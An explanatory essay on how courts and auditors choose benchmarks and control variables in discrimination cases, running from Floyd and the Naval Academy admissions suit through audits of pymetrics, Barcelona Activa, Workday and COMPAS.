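Judge Shira Scheindlin rejected the City's benchmark for two reasons. First, 88% of stops led to neither an arrest nor a summons, so most of the people stopped were probably innocent. She saw no reason to think that innocent people of each race would behave suspiciously in proportion to that race's share of crime suspects. Smith suggested that many stops had prevented crimes, but she called this speculation. Second, she found that police leaders had told officers to stop "the right people", meaning members of the groups that appeared most often in crime reports. If so, the suspect data matched the stops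 because of the practice the plaintiffs were challenging, which made the data unreliable as a benchmark.

An article from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, points out that men made up 91% of the people stopped, yet nobody accuses the police of sex discrimination, because men commit most crimes. This is a good objection to using population alone as the benchmark. It also applies to some extent to Fagan's benchmark, which adjusted for how much crime an area had but not for who committed it.

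The best reply is an earlier study from 1999, in which a team led by Fagan analysed 175,000 stops for New York's attorney general and adjusted for each racial group's crime rate in each precinct. Police were still significantly more likely to stop Black and Hispanic people than white people. The study covered 1998 and early 1999, so it can't show how large the disparity was in the years at issue in *Floyd*, but it suggests that the finding didn't depend entirely on ignoring the race of suspects.

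The outcomes of the stops provide some evidence that needs no benchmark. Police seized weapons in 1.0% of stops of Black people, 1.1% of stops of Hispanic people and 1.4% of stops of white people. This suggests that police stopped white people on stronger grounds, although averages can differ for other reasons.

Fagan's results also held when he changed the size of the areas and the length of the time periods. In a report published by the Center for Constitutional Rights, he explained that he had switched from quarters to months to answer one of the City's criticisms. The judge ruled against the City, and the police later adopted procedures that follow her reasoning. According to the NYPD Monitor's *13th Report and Submission Letter* (2021), officers may not target a racial group for stops just because it appears more often in local suspect data.

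### What the Naval Academy's files contained

After its lawsuit against Harvard, SFFA sued the US Naval Academy, which acknowledged considering race in admissions. The experts therefore argued about how much race mattered. SFFA's expert estimated this with a logit model that left out the letters of recommendation, personal statements and interview notes that admissions staff had read. *Litigating the Impact of Race* (Gurrea, Dutra and Schwartz, 2025) describes the dispute from the side of the Academy, which won. Gurrea testified for the Academy, and the other two advised its lawyers.

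Both experts agreed that the missing information probably distorted the estimate, but they disagreed about the direction. Suppose a model that omits hardship estimates that minority applicants have a 10-point advantage, and that having overcome hardship adds 20 points to anyone's chance of admission. If minority applicants are 15 percentage points more likely to have faced hardship, then 3 of the 10 points are due to hardship (0.15 × 20), and the effect of race is 7 points. If they are 15 percentage points less likely to have faced it, the effect of race is 13 points.

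SFFA's expert thought his estimate of the effect of race was too low. The estimate grew each time he added a recorded variable, such as test scores, because minority applicants were weaker on those variables, and he expected them to be weaker on the missing ones too. Gurrea replied that test scores don't show who has overcome hardship. The court agreed with Gurrea and found the estimate too high, because the model left out disadvantages and difficult experiences that were more common among minority applicants and helped them get in.

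Arcidiacono had made a similar argument in the Harvard case, inferring applicants' unrecorded qualities from their recorded ones. This argument is more persuasive when the two sets of qualities are alike, and the Academy could point to documents and testimony suggesting that they were not. But this evidence suggested only the direction of the error. Nobody had measured hardship for every applicant, so it remained unclear how much of the estimated effect hardship explained. SFFA appealed the ruling.

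### Who must show that a missing variable matters

After *Bazemore*, an employer can't defeat a regression just by naming a factor the regression left out. In *Sobel v. Yeshiva Univ.* (1988), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit required a defendant to show that the missing factors would weaken the evidence of a pay gap. The National Academies give judges similar advice in their reference manual. For example, a company that says technical skills explain why its older workers earn less might have to show that those skills are related to productivity.

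The employees must still start with a reasonable model, which should rule out the most common innocent explanations for a disparity. Judge Clark wrote in the Oracle case that they can't present just any disparity and leave the employer to disprove discrimination. In a 2019 case against the company Analogic, another Labor Department judge gave little weight to the OFCCP's regression because it omitted variables that the company used to set pay increases.

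So the employees have to account for the major factors, and the employer has to show that any others matter. Judges often decide which factors are major by asking how the employer made its decisions. In *Bazemore*, the employees could rely on an official's list of what determined pay. DeCani had no such witness, and Judge Bechtle criticised the women for not calling someone like a college provost to explain how colleges set salaries. For software, an auditor can often get a list of inputs from the developer, but someone still has to explain why each input is relevant to the decision.

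### When a control is tainted

Courts don't have a single test for tainted variables. One approach, which Judge Bechtle took with rank, is to ask whether the employer discriminated in the process that produced the variable. The National Academies cite a 1988 decision in which the court accepted rank as a control because the State University of New York had shown that it did not discriminate in initial rank or promotion.

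A judge in a 2018 case against Microsoft was more cautious about controls and approved of leaving out two variables that gender bias might have affected. By that standard, deCani could probably have left out rank, since a difference in promotion times was at least plausible. But the two rulings are not directly comparable, because the Microsoft judge was deciding whether experts could testify, while Judge Bechtle was deciding who had won.

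The manual's other examples are also hard to reconcile. In a 1991 case, an appeals court let an employer count only three years of seniority because of past discrimination, a compromise that resembles Ayres's proposal to cap a variable's effect. In another case that year, a court that had already found sex discrimination refused to control for experience gained before hiring when it calculated back pay, because doing so would have made the discrimination disappear. That kept the calculation consistent with the earlier finding, but it isn't evidence that the employer had influenced anyone's earlier experience. In a 1996 case about faculty pay, the appeals court left it for trial to decide whether a study should include performance measures. One judge thought a study without them was inadmissible, and another thought it was right to leave them out.

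Taint can also affect which outcome an analyst should compare. The manual explains that if women work fewer hours by choice, the analyst should compare hourly wages. If the employer gives women fewer hours because of their sex, the analyst should compare annual salaries, since hourly wages would hide the pay women lose by working fewer hours.

### What judges learn about choosing variables

The National Academies advise judges to expect a theory of how decisions are made before considering a regression. The expert should then look for other known explanations of the outcome and include those that can be measured. Including every possible variable is neither realistic nor useful, and irrelevant variables do the most harm in small samples like Swarthmore's.

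When an expert can't measure a variable, the manual allows them to reason about the direction of the error from omitting it. For instance, if women are known to be more skilled on average than men, a pay gap calculated without controlling for skill probably understates discrimination. The court in the Naval Academy case reasoned similarly.

The manual also warns that a defendant may be able to influence the explanatory variables, which can bias the usual tests. Judges therefore have good reason to ask where each control came from. But the manual doesn't specify how much evidence of bias should be enough to exclude a control, and the courts in the cases it cites disagree.

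### Expert evidence under Rule 702

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs whether an expert may testify in federal court. Under an amendment that took effect in December 2023, the party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. The expert's knowledge must help the judge or jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

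The conditions were mostly not new. But many judges had let experts testify despite doubts about their data or how they applied their methods, leaving juries to decide how much those doubts mattered. The committee that drafted the amendment called this a mistake, though it also said judges need not demand perfection.

The amendment probably makes *Bazemore* less protective of incomplete regressions, though it did not overturn the decision. An employee's lawyer can no longer assume that a judge will leave a missing variable to the jury, and must first persuade the judge that the model accounts for enough of the major factors to support the expert's conclusion. The Supreme Court had already said in a footnote to *Bazemore* that some regressions might be too incomplete to admit. Bloomberg Law's *US Supreme Court Again Strikes Down a Regression Model* reports that most courts ignored this warning.

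Judges had excluded some regressions even before the amendment. In 2017, for example, a Virginia court excluded an expert's report that did not control for specific job classification. The judge in the Microsoft case applied the same rule to the employer, excluding testimony from the company's expert because she had left younger, less experienced employees out of her data.

Excluding an expert matters most in jury trials and in class actions, where many courts apply the rule before they let a group sue together. It matters less when a judge decides the whole case. In the Oracle case, each side asked the judge to exclude expert evidence from the other, as the U.S. Department of Labor's *FOIA Frequently Requested Records* show. The judge refused both requests, heard the testimony and then rejected Madden's analysis. The Naval Academy won its case without asking the court to exclude SFFA's model.

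### What decided the cases

| Case | Disputed choice | What the judges accepted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarthmore | Whether to control for rank | Controlling for rank | The women had not proved bias in promotion |
| *Bazemore* | Whether a regression could omit county pay differences | The regression counted as evidence | It covered the major factors, and other evidence supported it |
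| Oracle | Whether to compare people across different jobs | Not the agency's comparison | It did not compare similar work, and there was little other evidence of steering |
| *Floyd* | Population and crime rates, or the race of suspects | Population and crime rates | Most people stopped were probably innocent, and police had targeted racial groups |
| Naval Academy | Whether a model could omit parts of applicants' files | Not SFFA's estimate | Documents and testimony showed what the model had missed |

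In four of the five cases, the judges relied heavily on evidence about how people made decisions. Statistical tests mattered most in the Swarthmore case, where the judge used them to decide that rank was not tainted. The burden of proof mattered most when evidence about how people made decisions was thin, as it was at Swarthmore and Oracle. None of the judges chose a model because it fitted the data best.

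These cases can't show how judges treat control variables in general, because many disputes settle before a judge chooses between the models. Grundy and colleagues report settlements of $118 million with Google and $215 million with Goldman Sachs in class actions over women's pay. In the Google case, the judge thought the class action could go ahead before the experts' disagreement was resolved, and the case then settled before anyone resolved it.

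As in the Harvard case, the parties also choose and pay their own experts. Iversen was a professor at the college he was defending. One judge's ruling on an expert's methods may not predict another's. A year before Judge Clark rejected Madden's analysis of Oracle, another Labor Department judge accepted her analysis of hiring at the car-rental company Enterprise and found the company liable. A review board set that decision aside in 2021 because the judge had applied the wrong legal standards.

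## Audits of deployed hiring tools

A company that sells hiring software may screen applicants for hundreds of employers, so an auditor has to decide whether to test all of the software's recommendations together or each job separately. In the two-job example, a large pooled gap disappeared within each job. By contrast, a study of the vendor pymetrics found a modest pooled gap and much larger gaps within many jobs.

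*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The data came from pymetrics, which could remove confidential information from the paper but not block its publication.

Applicants screened by pymetrics played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1. Pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, and employers were unlikely to consider anyone else.

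pymetrics (2023) says that it tries to prevent adverse impact by removing bias from each model before use, and that it checks again afterwards because results depend on who applies. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. However, a model that passes on a test set can still have an adverse impact on later applicants.

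### One pooled test or 772 separate ones

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is therefore 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The result changes when the same recommendations are divided up differently:

| Comparison | Result for Black applicants |
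|---|---|
| All applications pooled | Ratio of 0.90 |
| Average across positions | Ratio of 0.839 |
| By occupation group | Below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering (0.646) |
| Each position separately | Adverse impact in 136 of 772 positions (17.6%) |
| Each position, corrected for multiple tests | Adverse impact in 82 of 772 positions (10.6%) |

The 0.839 and the 0.90 differ because they measure different things. Bommasani and colleagues describe the 0.839 as a "microaverage across positions", so it appears to combine the ratios from separate positions instead of dividing one pooled rate by another. The figure for white applicants in the same column is 0.962, which supports this reading, because a pooled calculation would give exactly 1 to the group with the highest pooled rate. Within a position, each group is compared with whichever group did best there, which is partly luck, so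 a perfectly even-handed tool would still average somewhat below 1.

A hiring tool can pass an audit of its pooled ratio even if it would fail for every position separately. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants for one position, and 40% and 30% for a more selective one. The ratio is 0.75 for both. If white applicants split evenly between the positions and 80% of Black applicants apply for the less selective one, the pooled rates are 60% and 54%, and the ratio is 0.90. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. The paper's example is a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. The study doesn't report how much each of these effects contributed to the pymetrics result.

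Federal agencies measure adverse impact job by job, which supports testing separately. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the agencies' guidelines were meant for judging a single employer, so merging 156 employers is at best an incomplete way to apply them. They add that the official example for New York City's audit law also appears to merge employers.

The company's own researchers had earlier published averages for 60 jobs and found no difference that would prompt scrutiny. The ratio of Black to white selection rates averaged 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between jobs. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one job in ten would have had a ratio below 0.8. The two analyses may therefore describe much the same pattern, although small samples would account for some of those low ratios. The company's researchers also compared Black applicants with white applicants, while Bommasani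 and colleagues used the group with the highest selection rate in each position as the baseline, which can lower the ratio but not raise it.

### Correcting for many tests and leaving out small groups

Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. A significance test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 39 of 772 positions even if there were no real gaps, though requiring a ratio below 0.8 would remove some of them.

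The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the tests by p-value, which is the probability that a significance test calculates. It then finds the last test on the list whose p-value satisfies

p-value ≤ 5% × (rank of the test) / (number of tests),

and counts that test and every one ranked above it as significant. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%.

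The correction matters most for Hispanic applicants, reducing the number of positions with adverse impact from 46 to six, out of 748. For Asian applicants, the number falls from 75 to 47, out of 883. An auditor could therefore report adverse impact for Hispanic applicants in scattered positions or in almost none, depending on whether the correction is applied. The finding for Black applicants holds with or without the correction.

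Someone describing all of a vendor's models should correct for multiple tests. A person who sues over the one job they applied for has run only one test and doesn't need the correction. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, since the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. But if an agency searched hundreds of positions for the worst gap, it would risk false alarms just as the researchers do.

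The study also tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. The comparison for Black applicants covers 772 of the 1,746 positions, and the 17.6% is a share of those 772. Dividing by all 1,746 positions would give 7.8%, but would count the untested positions as fair.

Small positions can also pass because there is too little data. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of a position's 200 white applicants and 45% of its Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. With 60 Black applicants, the gap is about 2.06 standard errors, above the study's threshold of 1.96. With 40, it is about 1.75 standard errors and the position passes. This may partly explain why the positions with adverse impact after correction were only 10.6% of those tested but received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. A higher minimum number of applicants would exclude more positions where a gap is hard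 to detect, and would probably raise the percentage with adverse impact. The company's researchers had used a different rule, excluding groups that made up less than 2% of a job's applicants.

In the positions that failed after correction, pymetrics would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants if it had selected them at the highest rate of any group. The shortfall was larger for Asian applicants, at 29,320, because many more of them applied.

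### What the missing data could change

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Some employers didn't let pymetrics ask, and some applicants chose not to answer. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, because they couldn't count affected applicants who hadn't reported their race, and they couldn't test positions where too few applicants had reported it.

That is reasonable for the totals, but the ratio for any one position could be too high or too low. Suppose a model recommends half of 1,000 white applicants and half of 1,000 Black applicants. White applicants report their race 40% of the time, whether or not the model recommends them. Among Black applicants, 30% of those recommended and 50% of those rejected report theirs. The auditor would see 400 people from each group, with selection rates of 50% and 37.5%, and would calculate a ratio of 0.75 even though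 the model recommended both groups at the same rate. If rejected Black applicants were instead less likely to report their race than recommended ones, the audit could miss a real gap.

Applicants who disclose their race might differ from those who don't, because the games measure trust, which could also affect disclosure. In the company's earlier sample, about 85% of candidates answered the demographic survey, which is somewhat reassuring. If applicants elsewhere were as willing to answer, most of the missing data would come from employers that didn't ask. The ratios within the tested positions would then be more reliable, but those positions might not represent the rest.

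The study has no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so it cannot adjust for merit, as a risk-adjusted regression would, or show whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. It provides evidence for the first step of a disparate-impact case but does not settle whether the employer can justify using the tool.

### People whom every model rejected

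Testing each position separately also doesn't show how often people who apply to several positions are rejected from all of them. At the average rejection rate of 42%, four independent decisions would reject about 3% of people all four times. Among pymetrics applicants who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% all four times. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using the rejection rates of the positions people actually applied to, and still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

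One likely reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so a poor session could count against them at several employers. The researchers also examined an earlier experiment that had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if each company decided independently. The comparison isn't exact, because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs, but it suggests that relying on one vendor made repeated rejection more common.

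The researchers then had pymetrics score a sample of 939 applicants with 495 models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%, people would have needed to apply to about 25 positions similar to those they had chosen. Ten would have been enough if the decisions were independent. Such repeated rejection need not follow racial lines, so an auditor could find an impact ratio of 1 in every position and still miss it.

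### Barcelona's public employment agency

The pymetrics study covers a single step, the model's recommendation. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined a longer process at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. Her company, Eticas, audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
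2. The agency assigns it to one of its analysts.
3. The analyst chooses filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches a commercial platform called TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns a set of profiles.
6. The analyst picks a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and decides whom to hire.

TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency doesn't record which filters or keywords they use. It also doesn't know which candidates the search left out or how TalentClue ranks people. The audit could measure gaps in the results but couldn't determine whether the software, the analysts or the candidates' own profiles caused them.

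Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant. The shortlisting stage looks different once the comparison is limited to similar vacancies or candidates of similar age:

| Comparison | Women's shortlisting rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 0.79 |
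| Salary above €24,000 | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 0.76 |
| Ages 16–25 | 0.94 |
| Ages 26–35 | 0.87 |
| Ages 36–45 | 0.93 |
| Ages 46–55 | 0.77 |

Statisticians call this kind of comparison stratification, and the two-job example used it too. The gap disappeared in low-paid and part-time jobs but persisted in full-time and better-paid ones. The agency also matched women with vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average than those it matched with men. It matched women with lower-paid vacancies in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was significant in 12 of them, so the mix of sectors doesn't explain all of the salary gap.

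Galdón-Clavell is only partly right that the aggregate result hid these disparities, because the aggregate figure counts people hired while most of the other figures count people shortlisted. Women were also less likely to be shortlisted overall, by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 points in 2022. An auditor would have found that gap by measuring shortlisting instead of hiring, without stratifying. The hiring figure is also less reliable, since the agency doesn't systematically collect results from employers.

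The salary bands must leave out many of the pairings, because men's shortlisting rate was 11.89% overall but below 9.5% in all three bands, and an average can't be higher than every one of its parts. The audit also mostly held one characteristic fixed at a time. Full-time jobs tend to pay more, so the gaps in full-time and mid-salary jobs may largely be the same gap counted twice.

Galdón-Clavell had no data on skills, qualifications or work experience, so she couldn't compare equally qualified candidates. She argues that women's preferences can't explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts rather than candidates choose the matches. Differences in experience could still explain the gap.

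Education was available as a control variable, but adjusting for it would be contentious. Most groups with higher education were shortlisted at rates 40–42% below those of high-school graduates, and women were the majority in several of those groups. Controlling for education would therefore probably remove part of the gender gap. The adjustment would be legitimate if the agency's clients had good reason to avoid overqualified people. Otherwise it would hide a disparate impact.

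The audit treats two other findings as only indicative. Non-binary candidates had a shortlisting ratio of 0.295 compared with men, but the group had only 285 people, about ten of whom were shortlisted. Candidates from elsewhere in the EU had a ratio of 0.565 compared with Spanish candidates, and those from outside the EU had 0.631. The audit did not adjust these ratios for language skills. The figures for the non-EU group are also inconsistent. The paper reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of the 242 candidates to employers, but even one person would be 0.4%.

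Nobody over 55 appears in the data, although people aged 55 and over are 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may not have reached them, or someone may have removed their records. An impact ratio could not have revealed this, because it compares only people in the data.

The year of the audit mattered too. The gender gap in shortlisting shrank by about 80% between 2017 and 2022, but the overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%. That fall alone would have cut the gap to about 3.3 percentage points if women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same. The gap shrank further than that, which suggests that women's relative chances improved, though it doesn't show why.

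### Mobley v. Workday and the data nobody could test

Barcelona's auditor had the agency's cooperation. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are trying to show that a vendor's software discriminates, but they don't have its customers' records. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that employers rejected him every time. He and other applicants allege discrimination by age, race, sex and disability. The court hasn't decided whether any discrimination occurred.

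One disputed feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics. Workday told the court that this feature only connects employers to other companies' products.

The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. Workday had argued that there was no common policy to test because its tools' effects would vary between employers. Judge Rita Lin replied that some variation is normal in large disparate-impact cases, and that applicants can still use statistics to prove a policy's net effect. She cited a case against Costco in which the court accepted a nationwide analysis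 of promotions, although the company wanted to examine them region by region.

This is nearly the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues recommend. Pooling helps applicants when small gaps in the same direction add up to a significant one, and it helps a vendor when large gaps cancel out. Reporting results at both levels would show which had happened. Judge Lin was deciding only whether people could be notified of the lawsuit, which requires a low standard of proof. Workday can still try to show that its tools don't work as a single system.

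Workday also objected that the group would mix qualified and unqualified applicants. The judge ruled that qualifications are not part of the initial case for disparate impact, though they could affect damages and might make the claim harder to prove later. The applicants can therefore begin with a comparison that doesn't control for qualifications. If older applicants were more or less likely than younger ones to meet a job's requirements, that comparison would have omitted-variable bias.

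The applicants then asked for the data needed for such a comparison, but in May 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that Workday's contract gives customers ownership of their content, so the court found that Workday did not control it. The applicants had argued that the contract allows disclosure under a court order. According to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026), the district judge asked for a second look at whether having the records on its servers meant that Workday possessed them. In July the court ruled that it did not, because the records are in password-protected accounts that Workday may not freely access.

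The applicants also failed to obtain Workday's own bias tests. They argued that legal privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. The court sided with Workday because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that Workday did not waive the privilege by saying in a published fact sheet that it tests for bias. Outsiders know that Workday ran tests, but not which jobs, groups or control variables it chose.

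The missing records also affect the disability claim. In March 2026 the plaintiffs alleged that Workday's tools used signs of disability such as employment gaps and medical leave, according to HR Dive (2026). The court later allowed these proxy discrimination allegations to proceed. To test them, an analyst would need to know which applicants had these signs and how the tools scored them.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the applicants' request for broader class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, which give only Workday's side. Workday argues that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. If so, the applicants have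 no statistical evidence of an age gap yet, but an analysis without age data can't show that the software treats older people fairly either.

The 2025 order had suggested using graduation year as a proxy for age to identify people who should be notified. That proxy would be less reliable for measuring a gap between age groups. Suppose the software recommends 10% of older applicants and 15% of younger ones, a ratio of 0.67. If a quarter of the people in each group labelled by graduation year belong in the other, the measured rates are 11.25% and 13.75%. The ratio rises to 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. Some applicants also leave the year out, perhaps because they fear age discrimination.

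Workday makes another argument that comes closer to a controlled comparison. It says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. That is weak evidence, because most job applications fail anyway and the plaintiffs are not a random sample. A better test would compare the gap between older and younger applicants at the two sets of employers:

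effect of the feature = (age gap with the feature on) − (age gap with it off).

Employers that turn the feature on may differ in other ways from those that don't, so an analyst would ideally compare the same employers before and after they turn it on. Either comparison requires applicants' ages and outcomes, which the court has not required Workday to provide. Judge Lin is due to hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027.

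## Audits of risk scores, loan decisions and advertising

The applicants suing Workday don't yet have the ages and outcomes they would need for an audit. Outside auditors of courts, mortgage lenders, hospitals and advertising platforms have had better data, but they have rarely seen all the data the systems used. Their findings have depended on how they modelled age, whether they had credit scores, which outcome they compared and how they judged who was qualified for a job.

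### Two ways to compare COMPAS scores

COMPAS is a questionnaire-based score that US courts use to predict whether someone will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer the questionnaire, and the county uses their scores, from 1 to 10, mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis that matched two years of scores to later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction of higher risk. Its counts give these rates:

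| People compared | Rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Score of 5 or more | 59% | 35% |
| No new arrest within two years | Score of 5 or more | 45% | 23% |
| New arrest within two years | Score of 4 or less | 28% | 48% |
| Score of 4 or less | New arrest | 35% | 29% |
| Score of 5 or more | New arrest | 63% | 59% |

The raw disparity in scores is 24 percentage points. ProPublica stressed the second and third rows. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a given score should mean the same thing for everyone. The last row is reassuring by that standard, because a higher-risk score was followed by a new arrest about equally often in both groups.

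ProPublica was holding the outcome fixed and comparing scores, while Northpointe was holding the score fixed and comparing outcomes. The two comparisons are linked by an identity:

false alarm rate = (people with a new arrest ÷ people without one) × (wrong higher-risk scores ÷ correct ones) × (share of people with a new arrest who had a higher-risk score).

The formula gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants. The first term differs because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. Alexandra Chouldechova proved that when these rates differ, no imperfect score can satisfy both sides' standards at once, as *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) explains.

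Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica had failed to show that COMPAS was racially biased. They were right that unequal error rates alone don't show that the score treats similar people differently. But Northpointe's comparison relies on arrests. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate how often Black people commit crimes.

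### How age enters the COMPAS regression

ProPublica also ran a logit regression on 6,172 defendants, which comes closer to asking whether similar people got different scores. With *p* as the chance of a higher-risk score, its main terms were

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −1.526 + 0.477 × (Black) + 0.269 × (number of prior offences) + 1.308 × (under 25) − 1.356 × (over 45) + other terms.

The other terms covered sex, other racial groups, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended within two years. The coefficient of 0.477 is about seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The coefficient was 0.659 for a separate score that predicts violent crime.

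ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than similar white defendants to get a higher score. That figure is for a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and doesn't reoffend. ProPublica's equation puts his chance of a higher score at 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. If he has five prior offences, the coefficient for race is the same but the chances are 45% and 57%, so the Black defendant is only 26% more likely to get a higher score.

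Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, objected to the three age brackets. To work out how COMPAS uses age, they looked for the lowest score at each age among people with no known criminal history. They assumed that only youth was raising these people's scores. On the violent-crime scale, this lowest score falls by 0.205 points a year until about age 22, by 0.070 a year until the mid-thirties and more slowly after that.

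ProPublica's regression puts 19-year-olds and 24-year-olds in the same age bracket, but their scores differ by about 0.7 points on this curve. Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average than white defendants. If they were also younger within each bracket, the regression would attribute some of the effect of age to race, which is omitted-variable bias even though the model includes age brackets.

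Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) also made a mistake about age. An earlier draft of their paper said that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect, which the final version corrects to the three age brackets. Northpointe's published guide also gave a formula in which age seemed to have a straight-line effect. Rudin and her co-authors pointed out that the scores didn't fit it. According to their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), the company replied that the formula was an informal description.

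It is harder to say how much of the 0.477 would remain if age were handled better. Rudin and colleagues first repeated ProPublica's regression on their own processed data, with the same age brackets, and got a race coefficient of 0.521, so the race result doesn't depend on ProPublica's data processing. ProPublica's finding that women were 19% more likely than similar men to get a higher score may depend on it, since the coefficient for women fell from 0.221 to 0.124 and was no longer significant.

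They then subtracted their age curve from each person's general score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race. In a linear model, adding race reduced the typical prediction error from 0.573 points to 0.562. Improvements in other models were similarly small, so they concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

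But a sizeable average gap may improve prediction only slightly, because people within each group differ so much. If the defendants were split evenly between two racial groups, an improvement from 0.573 to 0.562 would imply a gap of at least 0.22 points between otherwise similar people (√(0.573² − 0.562²) ÷ 0.5). On the researchers' own curve for the general score, that is about the effect of being four years younger in one's twenties. The calculation is rough, since the data include other racial groups, but it suggests that the gap doesn't vanish when age is modelled more flexibly. The age brackets are therefore a good reason to distrust the exact coefficient, but they give little reason to think that the true figure is zero.

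### What the missing questionnaire answers could explain

A gap that remains after adjusting for age and criminal history could still have several causes. The general score also uses answers to 12 questions about work and education and 10 about substance abuse, and outsiders don't have those answers. One of the questions is how hard it is to find a job that pays above the minimum wage.

Suppose one risk score adds a point for being Black. Another ignores race but adds two points for difficulty finding work, which 60% of Black defendants and 10% of white defendants report. Both scores create an average gap of one point between Black and white defendants (2 × 0.5 for the second), and an auditor who sees only race, age and criminal history can't tell them apart. The first score is clearly disparate treatment. Whether the second has an unjustified disparate impact depends on how well difficulty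 finding work predicts crime.

Even the inputs outsiders have may differ from the company's. Rudin and her co-authors were surprised to find that COMPAS seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history. Northpointe replied that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin's team had counted charges. When the team reran the analysis with arrests for their rejoinder, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between the scores and criminal history. Charges are therefore an imprecise substitute for arrests when an analyst adjusts for criminal history.

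ProPublica's control for reoffending has a similar weakness. Two people with the same 40% risk can have different outcomes, so whether someone reoffended is a noisy measure of their risk. Controlling for it removes only some of the difference in risk between the groups. The outcome was also unknown when COMPAS calculated the score.

### Later analyses of the COMPAS data

Researchers have repeatedly reanalyzed these records, and their choices have added to the disagreement. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data, because it dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they hadn't reoffended. This inflates the rates of new arrests in the last two rows of the table but has little effect on the false alarm rates, because ProPublica calculated those only among people who hadn't reoffended.

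The length of the follow-up can also decide what an audit finds. Han and colleagues compared how soon Black and white defendants in the same risk category had a new arrest, and found no significant difference in the first months. In the low-risk category, a gap became detectable after about nine months, so an auditor who stopped at six months would have reported parity. The gap persisted among people with exactly the same score. In ProPublica's two-year counts, 35% of low-scoring Black defendants had a new arrest, compared with 29% of low-scoring white defendants.

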